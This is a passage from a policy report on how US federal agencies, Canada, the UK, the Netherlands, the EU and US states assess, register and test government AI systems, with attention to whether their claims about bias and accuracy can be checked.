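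| Use that does not comply | Agencies must "stop using the AI until they achieve compliance" | The agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" |
| Waivers | The chief AI officer may waive a practice and must tell OMB within 30 days | The same |
| Pilots | No general exemption, though agencies could test AI in controlled conditions first | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
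| Finding that a presumed case does not qualify | Only the chief AI officer can make it, after a documented risk assessment, and must tell OMB within 30 days | "An appropriate agency official" makes it and notifies the chief AI officer in writing |

Each agency appoints a senior official, the chief AI officer, to oversee its use of AI. This officer may waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The standard is loose, but the officer must apply it to a specific system, in writing, and renew the waiver every year.

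The exemption for pilots is easier to stretch. A pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", but the memo sets no maximum for either, and the agency has to apply the minimum practices only "where practicable". A two-year trial on every benefit claim in one state might qualify. In 2025 it also became easier for an agency to find that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, because a less senior official can make the finding and the memo no longer requires a risk assessment. The text of M-25-21 requires agencies to show these findings to OMB only on request, although its closing table lists them among the things agencies report directly.

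Neither memo covers AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices.

### Which findings would breach the wording on bias

M-24-10 came closer to covering outcomes. Agencies had to assess whether rights-impacting AI caused "significant disparities in the model's performance" across demographic groups. An agency would have breached this requirement by never comparing groups, but not by finding a large gap, because its next duty was to mitigate the gap.

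Young did not specify whether "significant" meant statistically significant or large enough to matter. If it meant statistically significant, an agency could avoid finding a significant disparity by testing fewer people. Young also left the choice of metric open, giving accuracy, precision and reliability in predicting outcomes as examples of performance. An agency using COMPAS, which scores people's risk of reoffending, could have reported no significant disparity in precision and left out the gap in false positives.

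Agencies then had to mitigate disparities that led to "unlawful discrimination or harmful bias" or that decreased equity. If they could not "adequately mitigate" a risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the AI for decisions. If an agency cut a disparity from 10 points to 6, nobody could show that this was inadequate unless the agency had first said what would be adequate.

The wording of M-25-21 is weaker. Friedler and Selbst point out that it drops the words "equity" and "bias". The paragraph on testing before use does not mention demographic groups. In the impact assessment, agencies must describe any data they hold on legally protected classes and plan for expected harms "such as unlawful discrimination". Once the AI is in use, they must look for adverse impacts, "including those that may violate laws" on civil rights, and make "appropriate mitigations".

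Under these phrases, an error gap of any size is a breach only if it amounts to unlawful discrimination or if the agency's response was not "appropriate". Whether a gap is unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion, and the Trump administration reads the law narrowly. Friedler and Selbst cite an executive order in which the president declared that disparate-impact liability "violates our Constitution". An official who accepts that view could treat unequal error rates as lawful unless someone intended them. Vought's edit to Young's list of risk factors also fits this reading, replacing AI outputs that "have a discriminatory effect" with outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic".

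Some of the deletions may be tidying, since M-25-21 is about a third shorter than its predecessor and merging the two categories made some text redundant. Friedler and Selbst accept that this could explain parts of the change, but think deliberate weakening is more likely. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo, so she is not neutral, though anyone can check the deletions. It is also hard to see how an agency could look for violations of civil rights law without comparing groups, so the monitoring duty arguably still implies a comparison, but only "where feasible" and with no threshold for how large a gap would be a problem.

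### The impact assessment, item by item

M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys high-impact AI. It has seven items.

| Item | What the agency documents | What could prove the entry wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A. Purpose and benefit | The AI's intended purpose and expected benefit, compared with existing processes | A later measurement, if the agency named a metric |
| B. Data | A summary of the data, how the agency or vendor collected it, and its fitness for the purpose | An inspection of the data |
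| C. Potential impacts | Possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigation | Very little, since the entry lists possibilities |
| D. Reassessment | A schedule and procedures for repeating the assessment | A missed date |
| E. Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | The agency's accounts |
| F. Independent review | Comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the AI | Evidence that the reviewer did help |
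| G. Risk acceptance | The signature of the person accepting the risk | A missing signature |

Under item A, the agency can support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". Young used the same phrase in 2024 but allowed qualitative analysis only where measurement was not feasible, and expected agencies to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The 2025 version does not rank metrics above qualitative analysis. An agency can therefore write that its fraud flag will "help investigators focus on the most important cases", a claim that no later result could contradict.

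None of the seven items explicitly requires the results of the test an agency must run before using the AI. Under M-24-10, agencies were supposed to demonstrate "through test results" that the AI would achieve its benefits and that they had sufficiently reduced its risks, "or else the agency should not use the AI". An independent evaluator also had to review those results. M-24-10 didn't set a number either, but it made the decision to use the AI depend on the test results. It also required a new test at least once a year, whereas item D of M-25-21 lets agencies choose their own interval.

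The independent reviewer works for the same agency, as under the earlier memo. An insider can see confidential data and source code, and may understand the work better than an outside auditor. But the reviewer answers to the same leadership as the people who want to use the system. The reviewer must identify "any potential concerns or gaps", and the agency must show these comments to the person who accepts the risk, but nobody has to respond to them.

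That person then signs, which is useful because someone inside the agency can later be asked to explain the decision. The signature does not record how much risk they accepted, and Vought encouraged agencies to assign the task to officials "at the lowest appropriate level".

Neither memo sets a numerical threshold for errors, gaps between groups or benefits. Most of the numbers in M-25-21 are deadlines.

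### What agencies must publish

Under M-25-21, agencies must publish a plan for complying with the memo and an annual inventory of their AI uses. Larger agencies must also publish an AI strategy. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, and of each finding that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, with the justification. Where practicable, they must also release custom-built AI code as open source, which could allow outsiders to run their own tests. They may withhold code if a contract forbids releasing it or if doing so would put their operations at risk.

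The memo does not require agencies to publish the impact assessment, the test and monitoring results, the reviewer's comments or the certification of a pilot. OMB can ask for evidence that an agency has followed the minimum practices, so OMB staff may see much more than the public does.

M-24-10 did not require agencies to publish their assessments either, but it urged them to disclose documentation of their decisions on discrimination. It also required them to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as labelling a transaction fraudulent. Friedler and Selbst treat the removal of this duty as part of a shift away from individual rights. The removal also makes errors less likely to be discovered, because people who do not know that software flagged them are unlikely to challenge it. M-25-21 still provides for human review and appeals "when appropriate", but it creates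 no rights for the public.

### The case for general wording

Friedler and Selbst give a good defence of writing rules this way. They call the memos "intermediate instruments", meaning documents that turn broad principles into steps that many different organisations can follow. The 2024 inventory listed more than 2,000 uses of AI, and OMB has a single technical office to oversee them. Its staff can't be expected to know how many veterans at risk of suicide one model can acceptably miss, or how many bullfrogs another can. Clinicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs and biologists at the Department of the Interior are better placed to judge. OMB's staff can still check whether an agency has completed an assessment, even without expertise in medicine or biology. Friedler and Selbst conclude that OMB's requirements have to focus on risk-management steps rather than outcomes.

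A single error limit set by OMB for all uses could also do harm. Clinicians might accept many false alarms to reach one more veteran at risk, but the same false positive rate would be intolerable in software that identifies criminal suspects. Friedler and Selbst consider it neither feasible nor advisable for OMB to write a separate limit for every use.

General wording may also last longer. The new administration was hostile to the first memo's emphasis on equity but kept the minimum practices and the duty to stop. It would probably have deleted a list of maximum allowed racial disparities.

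OMB could instead make each agency choose its own numbers. Before testing a high-impact system, the agency would have to record the metric, the groups, the limit and what it would do if the result exceeded the limit. OMB's staff could check that the agency made these entries before the test and reported the result, without having to judge whether the limit was wise. Veterans Affairs' metric could be the share of veterans, by age and sex, who later attempted suicide despite a low risk score. Interior would probably not have to do anything, because detecting bullfrogs is unlikely to be high-impact. Such a rule therefore has to fit a narrower range of systems than Friedler and Selbst's example suggests, though that range still includes robots, medical devices and benefit decisions.

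Vought already assumed that agencies have some limit in mind. They must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", so someone has to decide what that level is. The change would be for agencies to write that level down before the test.

An agency could still choose a limit so generous that its system could never fail, but if it had to publish the limit, outsiders could at least see this and object. Rare outcomes such as suicide are a harder problem, because comparing small groups might take years and an honest agency would often have to report "insufficient information". For software that summarises documents, staff may not agree on what counts as an error.

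A more serious risk is that agencies would avoid the rule. The more work a high-impact label brings, the more reason agencies have to decide that a system is not a principal basis for any decision or action. A requirement to set thresholds would therefore need a clearer definition of "principal basis." With one, the requirement looks workable for systems that score or classify people, which include most of the systems that raise the bias concerns discussed so far.

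### What agencies can demand from vendors

An agency that buys AI may not be able to make a checkable claim without its vendor's help. Under both memos, an agency that lacks access to the code, model or data must find another way to test, such as querying the system or sending test data to the vendor and obtaining the results. The agency can run the queries itself, but if it sends data, it relies on the vendor to report the results honestly.

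Young recommended "regularly evaluating claims made by Federal contractors", including by testing products where the agency planned to use them. Following this advice would have caught the main fault in Essex, where the police relied on results for a different company's algorithm. M-25-21 recommends something similar, but only "where practicable". It also advises agencies to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data, which would inflate the results.

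*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a companion memo on purchasing numbered M-25-22, told agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI. OECD (2026) lists tracking performance and managing risk among the memo's themes. According to a passage that Friedler and Selbst quote, contracts for high-impact uses "must ensure compliance with minimum risk management practices". That gives an agency grounds to demand that a vendor cooperate with testing. But the practices contain no thresholds, so a contract that only repeats them won't contain any either. An agency could add its own thresholds and make payment depend on meeting them.

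### Whether political neutrality can be tested

The government has gone further on political slant in large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB followed with instructions in December in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies (Crowell & Moring, *White House Imposes Transparency Requirements on Contractors*). The memo is due to lapse in December 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*).

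Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose their models' political bias. This requirement applies to chatbot vendors, but OMB does not explicitly ask agencies to measure whether fraud flags are wrong more often for one ethnic group than for others. Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

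*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the two principles. Under the first, models must be truthful when users ask for facts and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". An evaluator could test both requirements by asking some questions with well-established answers and some that experts agree are unsettled, then counting the errors.

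The second principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It gives one example but no rule for recognising others. A tester who looked only for that example would miss slant in the opposite direction.

A tester could measure something narrower, such as how often a model refuses to argue for a range of policies from each party. "The refusal rates for the two parties' policies differ by less than 2 percentage points" is a falsifiable claim. But a model could pass this test and still choose its facts selectively. The two principles can also conflict. If the evidence supports one party's factual claim, a truthful model will look partisan in a test that rewards balance. The tester has to decide beforehand which questions are factual, and the parties often disagree about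 that.

The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Because the rule covers only intentional encoding, two models could give identical answers even though only one developer had broken it. Proof would have to come from the developer's internal records, such as training instructions. In its October 2026 contract templates, the Defense Department asks vendors for documentation, but Harper reports that the department expects to get less from sellers further removed from the original developer.

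The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had more trouble turning the principles into a contract. Its June draft would have let the government run unannounced tests using its own benchmarks, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The government would have had to reveal its methods only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a contractor. Secrecy keeps vendors from training a model to pass the tests, but it also keeps them from knowing in advance what standard they have to meet. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the objections extended to the draft's "unbiased AI principles".

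GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. It applies where an LLM is a material feature of the product and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. It therefore would not cover a conventional fraud score or face-matching software. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" is gone. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. This duty concerns process, so a slanted answer would not in itself be a breach.

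The government still "reserves the right" to assess models for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend a model at any time. An official could choose the factor after seeing the model's answers, and the vendor would have no agreed measure for disputing the finding. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how technically and contractually "unworkable" the original requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left less room for political misuse,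 but still some.

One provision could easily be made testable. It requires a contractor to report, within seven days, any "material change that materially increases" bias in a model's outputs. To know whether bias has increased, someone has to run the same test on the old and new versions. If the agency and vendor agreed beforehand on the test and on how large an increase is material, either could show that a required report was missing.

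## Impact assessments and registers in Canada, Europe and US states

US federal agencies have to write impact assessments but can keep them private, while Canadian departments have to publish theirs. The UK, the Netherlands and some US states have set up inventories of government AI, and the EU is building one. People outside government can therefore see more documents in these places, but not necessarily more test results.

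| | Who must file | Must a test result appear? | Who reviews the filing | If an agency does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Federal departments, for systems that help make decisions about people | No | One or two experts chosen by the department, except at the lowest impact level | Any lawful measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate |
| UK transparency records | Central departments and some of their agencies | There is a field for performance, but no set metric | Government staff | No penalty |
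| Dutch algorithm register | Nobody, under the law at its launch | No | The agency itself | No penalty |
| EU AI Act | Public bodies, for listed high-risk uses | Not from the public body, though the vendor must declare accuracy | A regulator receives the assessment | Each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
| California's inventory | State agencies, through the Department of Technology | Only research that already exists | The Department of Technology compiles the answers | No penalty |

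### Canada's questionnaire, from answers to duties

Canada has the oldest and most detailed of these regimes. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that sets management rules for the federal government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and covers systems used for "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". The directive covers more than OMB's principal-basis test does. The invented fraud flag would count even if an investigator made every decision, because flagging a claim is an assessment of the claimant. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of a decision the rules cover.

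Before using such a system, a department completes an algorithmic impact assessment. This is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. Each answer earns points, and the six risk areas have these maximums:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
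| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions, on matters such as consultation, data quality and privacy, are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these may deduct 15% from its risk score. With less than 80%, it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four impact levels. Each level brings its own duties, listed here from the 2023 text of the directive:

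| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

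Suppose the fraud flag scores 90 risk points, or 53%. That is Level III, so a person has to make the final decision and the head of the department has to approve the system. If the department has 61 mitigation points (79%), its risk score stays at 53%. If it earns one more point, for example for a consultation, it has 62 (81%) and deducts 13.5 points from its risk score, which falls to 45%. The flag is then at Level II, where the system may decide alone and nobody senior has to approve it.

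### What the score measures

The score measures how much harm a system could do and how many precautions the department reports. It is useful for deciding which systems deserve the most scrutiny, but it does not measure how often a system is wrong. The fraud flag would get the same score whether it picked out 10% of honest older claimants or 30%, provided the department gave the same answers about its data, safeguards and expected effects.

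The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it means that missing knowledge can lower the risk score. If the department in the example did not know the answers to questions worth six of its 90 risk points, its score would fall to 84, or 50%, and the flag would drop to Level II. Departments must be ready to supply documentary evidence on request, but there may be no document showing that someone should have known the answer.

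The questions proposed in the 2024 review have a similar limitation. One was "Have you assessed / will you assess system performance" for clients of different ages, races, genders and so on. A department could answer yes without having tested anything. Another was about how serious it would be for the system to wrongly include or overlook someone, with four options from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", but it did not cover how many people this would happen to.

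The directive itself contains the duty to test. Its 2023 text requires "developing processes" so that the data and model "are tested for unintended biases" before launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study, describes the current duty as also covering accuracy. A department breaches the duty if it has no process for testing, but, as with the US memos, it is hard to name a test result that would be a breach. According to openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive told members of parliament that people putting it into practice wanted to know "the acceptable standards or the bar that they'd need to meet", which nobody had developed.

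Some other parts of the directive are stronger than their US equivalents. A department that licenses proprietary software must keep the government's right to test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside parties examine it. Departments must also publish information on how effectively a system meets its programme's objectives. This information could count as an outcome claim, although the department chooses the measure.

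The expert review comes closest to an outside check. According to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), the department picks its own reviewer and can publish either the whole review or a plain-language summary. At Level II, the reviewer may work for another part of government. A department can avoid hiring a reviewer by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. A good reviewer might well insist on seeing error rates by group, but the directive does not require the summary to include them.

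### How well Canadian departments have complied

The first results were poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The defence department had not completed a required assessment. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, more than four years after compliance became compulsory. Nearly half came from the immigration department, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024).

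It is hard to tell how many assessments are missing. In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Many of these probably make no decision about a client and so need no assessment. The other 14% would be about 57 systems, though some may still be in development. The register fields that the study lists include purpose, developer, data sources and results, but not impact level or whether the directive applies. According to the OECD, the register was compiled from older material, including published assessments and answers to information requests. A system that departments had never documented could easily be absent from both the register and the published assessments.

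Process claims, such as that a department published its assessment on time, are easier to check. Until 2023 a department could publish its assessment after launching the system. The *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* listed the timing of release among the directive's problems, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed making publication a condition of launch. The 2023 amendments adopted this proposal. The Government of Canada puts a release date on each assessment in its online portal, so anyone who knows when a system went live can compare the two dates and show that a department was late.

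The directive permits any consequence available under the Financial Administration Act, but the Secretariat's plans suggest that it had not been checking compliance closely. One goal of the 2024 review was to "increase and verify" compliance. The review proposed that a senior official sign a report on each system before launch, and that the Secretariat publish an annual summary of these reports. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have the official approve a summary of how the system's use is "fair, effective, transparent and meets the requirements of the Directive". That wording treats the system's fairness as given, though it is still an open question. A more useful proposal would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, producing counts that an auditor could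 inspect.

Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the latest version of the directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), so it is too early to judge whether the changes have helped.

In Ontario, which sets its own rules, the auditor general independently audited the provincial government's AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). CP24 (2026) reported that the audit found that AI note-taking used by some family doctors produced inaccuracies, and that thousands of civil servants were using unsafe AI websites. The inaccuracies were in a system's output, and neither a risk score nor a yes-or-no answer about testing would have revealed them.

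### The UK's transparency records

The UK asks public bodies to describe each tool but does not score it. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) gives them a common format for publishing information about algorithms that affect decisions about members of the public. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers, a short explanation for the public and a longer technical one for specialists. The second tier has fields for the model's version and performance, impact assessments, and risks and how the department is dealing with them.

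A department could use these fields to publish error rates for each group or to write only that staff monitor performance regularly. The form allows both answers because it doesn't specify a metric, comparison groups or a threshold.

The government made the records mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. Many departments ignored the requirement at first, according to a Guardian report from late that year cited in ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*. In May 2025, the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* announced 26 new records from central government and 10 from local and devolved bodies. They range from the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer to software that helps decide which garages inspectors should visit. The garage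 software resembles the fraud flag, since a garage owner might reasonably want to know how often it picks out honest businesses.

The threat of embarrassment seems to have produced more records, but not necessarily the most important ones. Police forces are not required to file records, so Essex Police did not have to file one for its facial recognition cameras. Figures on bias in a British benefit-fraud model became public through a freedom of information request rather than the register.

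### The Dutch register and rights assessment

The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022 without a law obliging agencies to use it. An agency can describe an algorithm's purpose, legal basis and data, and link to any assessment it has done. Das and colleagues, reviewing the literature for their work on the US inventories, report that studies of Dutch organisations have found selective disclosure, limited access and widely varying practices in managing register entries. Readers can infer almost nothing from an algorithm's absence from a voluntary register, since the agency may not use such an algorithm or may have decided not to list it.

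Dutch agencies can also use a fundamental rights and algorithm impact assessment, or FRAIA. A team meets to discuss why it wants the algorithm, what data and methods it will use, and what staff will do with the output. The team then considers which rights the algorithm affects and whether the interference is proportionate to the aim. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the FRAIA produces no score that someone could manipulate, but it may also give outsiders no definite statement to test.

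The Dutch government piloted the assessment on real projects. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommends, among other things, sharing knowledge between municipalities that use the same algorithm and clarifying how the FRAIA relates to the many other assessments agencies must consider. Sharing would be especially valuable for testing. If ten municipalities buy the same fraud software, one test large enough to detect a gap between groups, followed by smaller local checks, is more useful than ten separate discussions of the software's risks.

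### What the EU will require from public bodies

The EU's AI Act will make this kind of assessment compulsory. Under Article 27, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most of the high-risk systems the act lists, such as software that decides who is eligible for benefits. The body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs. It must then send the results to a regulator.

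None of these items is a test result. An agency could accurately list "higher error rates for older claimants" as a risk without having measured the rates. The article also does not require the agency to consult the people affected. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), a report for a Spanish coalition of civil society groups, calls for public participation in the assessments and enough transparency for outsiders to oversee them.

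Article 49 requires public bodies to register their use of these systems in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section the public cannot see. A false match can do particular harm in those areas, though police may have good reasons to keep some details of their methods secret.

The database may be more informative about vendors than about agencies. The act requires a vendor to state a high-risk system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Except in policing and migration, the vendor must also put those instructions in the database. A reader could then compare a public body's claim with the vendor's figure. That figure may come from a different population or task, as in Essex, and the act sets no minimum accuracy.

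These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses. Public bodies have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. There is therefore no enforcement record yet. The act lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies, so penalties for a missing assessment may vary widely.

When the European Commission proposed the amendments in late 2025, it also proposed letting vendors and users of any AI system process sensitive personal data, with safeguards, to detect and correct bias. This would help agencies that lack ethnicity data and remove one of the more credible excuses for not testing.

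### California's empty inventory and New York's narrower law

A 2023 California law required the state's Department of Technology to compile an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for example on housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. The inventory is supposed to cover each system's benefits, any research on how well it works, and measures to reduce the risk of inaccurate or biased decisions.

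In 2025 the news site CalMatters reported that the department had asked nearly 200 state bodies about high-risk systems and that none had declared one. Yet the state's prison service uses scores that predict reoffending, and its unemployment agency had used software to score claims for fraud. Both appear to fit the definition, which includes systems that only assist a decision.

California's claim "We have no high-risk systems" is an excellent assurance claim in one respect, because a single counterexample would disprove it. Journalists could name possible counterexamples within days, but this did not settle the matter. Agencies answered the survey themselves, and the department largely relied on their answers. An agency can argue that its score merely informs staff, and the law doesn't assign anyone to rule on that argument or penalise a wrong answer. The dispute is much like the one over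 "principal basis" in the federal memos, although California's wording leaves agencies less room to make this argument.

New York went further with a law, signed in December 2024, that required state agencies to assess automated decision systems at least every two years, including by testing them for accuracy and bias. If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system. This was one of the few rules anywhere that tied a bad finding directly to a consequence, though it did not define how large a disparity counted as bias. Amendments in early 2025 narrowed the law to requiring an inventory of the state's AI and disclosure of automated tools for employment decisions. An agency can meet both requirements by describing its software correctly, even if the software performs badly.

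### What registers rarely ask

These gaps are common. Das and colleagues cite a 2024 report that found 69 active public repositories of government algorithms worldwide, and a study that compared registers across 72 countries. The study found that the registers share a core of descriptive fields but rarely cover appeals, risks or evaluation by outsiders. A person would need that information to challenge a decision or to find out whether anyone independent had checked the system.

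Adding a field to a register does not guarantee that anyone will fill it in. Developers documenting AI models and datasets complete the sections on limitations and evaluation least often. Researchers have also found problems, including wrongful refusals of benefits, that a system's register entry did not reveal. Das and colleagues found that Canadian departments' entries emphasise technical capability and efficiency, and mostly leave out staff discretion, training and the handling of uncertain outputs. They conclude that such a register offers "visibility without contestability". An entry that reports only time saved does give an affected person little to dispute, though the researchers' conclusion may be a little harsh for a first edition.

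Register entries also change. Two German platforms kept no earlier versions of their entries and published no requirement to update them. If an agency there replaced "tested on all age groups" with "tested", a later reader would have no way to tell. Keeping dated versions would take little effort and would stop an agency from quietly withdrawing a claim once someone had started to check it.

Penalties are rare too. Australia requires agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, but ADM+S points out that it neither penalises agencies that don't nor keeps a central list of those that do. Publishing a detailed, unflattering entry therefore exposes an agency to a risk it could avoid by publishing nothing.

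### Whether assessments help even if nobody outside can check them

Supporters of impact assessments can reasonably argue that the main purpose is to make officials think before they build or buy a system. A team that has to list who might be harmed may notice that it never planned to test the system on older claimants, and fix this before any member of the public could complain. On this view, an assessment can succeed without containing any checkable statements. Officials may also be franker about problems if they know that critics will not read the document.

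Some features of Canada's tool fit this argument. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and the 15% deduction rewards them for adding safeguards. Officials told Kaye that assessments are better when people from different disciplines work on them together. These officials are well placed to know, though they also run the process.

The research evidence is thin. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) asked 38 university students to complete one of three assessments, including Canada's, for an imagined generative AI system. Comparing their answers before and after gave preliminary evidence that the exercise changed how they saw the system's risks. The students also doubted how well the forms would help foresee and reduce harm. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), AI practitioners and compliance specialists who tried a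 new template expected to use it to guide design as well as to show compliance. Both studies make the defence more plausible, but neither observed a public body changing a real system because of an assessment.

San José, California, ran a pilot in which cameras collected images to train software to spot potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people were living in. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, from Data & Society, reports that the research institute was already working with the city's privacy office on an assessment process that would let community groups respond to the pilot and help determine its scope. Residents could object to the city looking for tents at all, an issue that an accuracy test would not cover.

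Governments have assessed the impact of ordinary policies for much longer, and their record is not very encouraging. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, found that officials carry out plenty of assessments, but that many are limited at best or missing for the policies that need them most. According to the review, much of the research is old, and academics find it easier to criticise than to praise. The finding still matters for the defence, because a private assessment can only improve a design if officials do it properly, and outsiders cannot see whether they have.

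Canada could use documents it already has to test the defence that impact assessments improve design. Departments publish only the second assessment, which they complete before launch. If they published the first as well, anyone could count how often a department had changed its data, added a human check or dropped a feature between the two. Frequent changes would be good evidence for the defence, although a department might have made some of them anyway. If the two versions were nearly always the same, the defence would be much harder to believe.

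## What studies of the US inventories found

The annual US inventories contain much less information about each system than Canadian impact assessments do, but they cover thousands of systems. Researchers can therefore compare agencies with one another and compare each agency's answers with its earlier ones.

### What OMB asks about risk

Most of the questions in OMB's 2025 questionnaire are about what a system does, who built it and what data it uses. If a system is both high-impact and fully deployed, the agency has to answer nine more questions about risk. For seven of them, including the one about pre-deployment testing, the agency picks one answer from a list. For another, it ticks the ways it consulted users and the public. The only free-text question of the nine is about the system's potential impacts and how the agency identified them.

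None of the nine asks for a metric, a result, a threshold or a description of the test population. The hypothetical agency that tested its fraud flag on 5,000 honest claimants in each age group would give the same answer on testing as an agency that tried its software on 50 files. It could describe its test data in a separate free-text field about training and evaluation data, but it would not have to report the results.

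The 2024 questionnaire was longer. Das and colleagues set the two side by side, and these are the main differences in the questions on risk:

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Had the agency tested the AI in operational or real-world conditions? | Had it tested the AI before deployment? |
| Gaps between groups | What had the agency done to detect and mitigate "significant disparities" in performance? | No question |
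| Human involvement | Could the AI make a significant decision without it? | No question |
| Notice and opting out | How did the agency notify people, and could they choose a human alternative? | No question |
| Operator training | No question | Was there "sufficient and periodic" training? |
| Fail-safe | No question | Was there an "appropriate" fail-safe? |

Even the 2024 question on disparities was about steps, so an agency could have answered "We compared error rates by age and sex" without giving any rates. But an agency that had never compared groups would have had to admit this, leave the answer blank or write something false. No question in the 2025 version limits an agency to those three options.

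OMB also dropped a question about whether documentation, such as performance metrics, was available for review within the agency. The question seems worth keeping, because in 2024 agencies reported complete documentation for 17% of entries, limited documentation for 32% and none for 16%.

### What agencies wrote about testing and monitoring

Agencies now answer the question on testing by choosing from a list, so fuller statements about testing and monitoring mostly appear elsewhere in the inventories. The three entries below are for Department of Homeland Security systems. Das and colleagues quote the first and third. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* quotes the second, which concerns Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to match faces, fingerprints and identity documents.

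| System | What the entry states | Kind of claim | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score, which staff use in managing people's cases (2024) | Staff addressed false positives and bias "through error analysis during model testing and model performance monitoring" | Process | Records showing that nobody analysed the errors |
| Mobile Fortify (2025 inventory, updated in June 2026) | "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" | Process | The absence of any protocol, though not a poor one, since "sufficient" has no definition |
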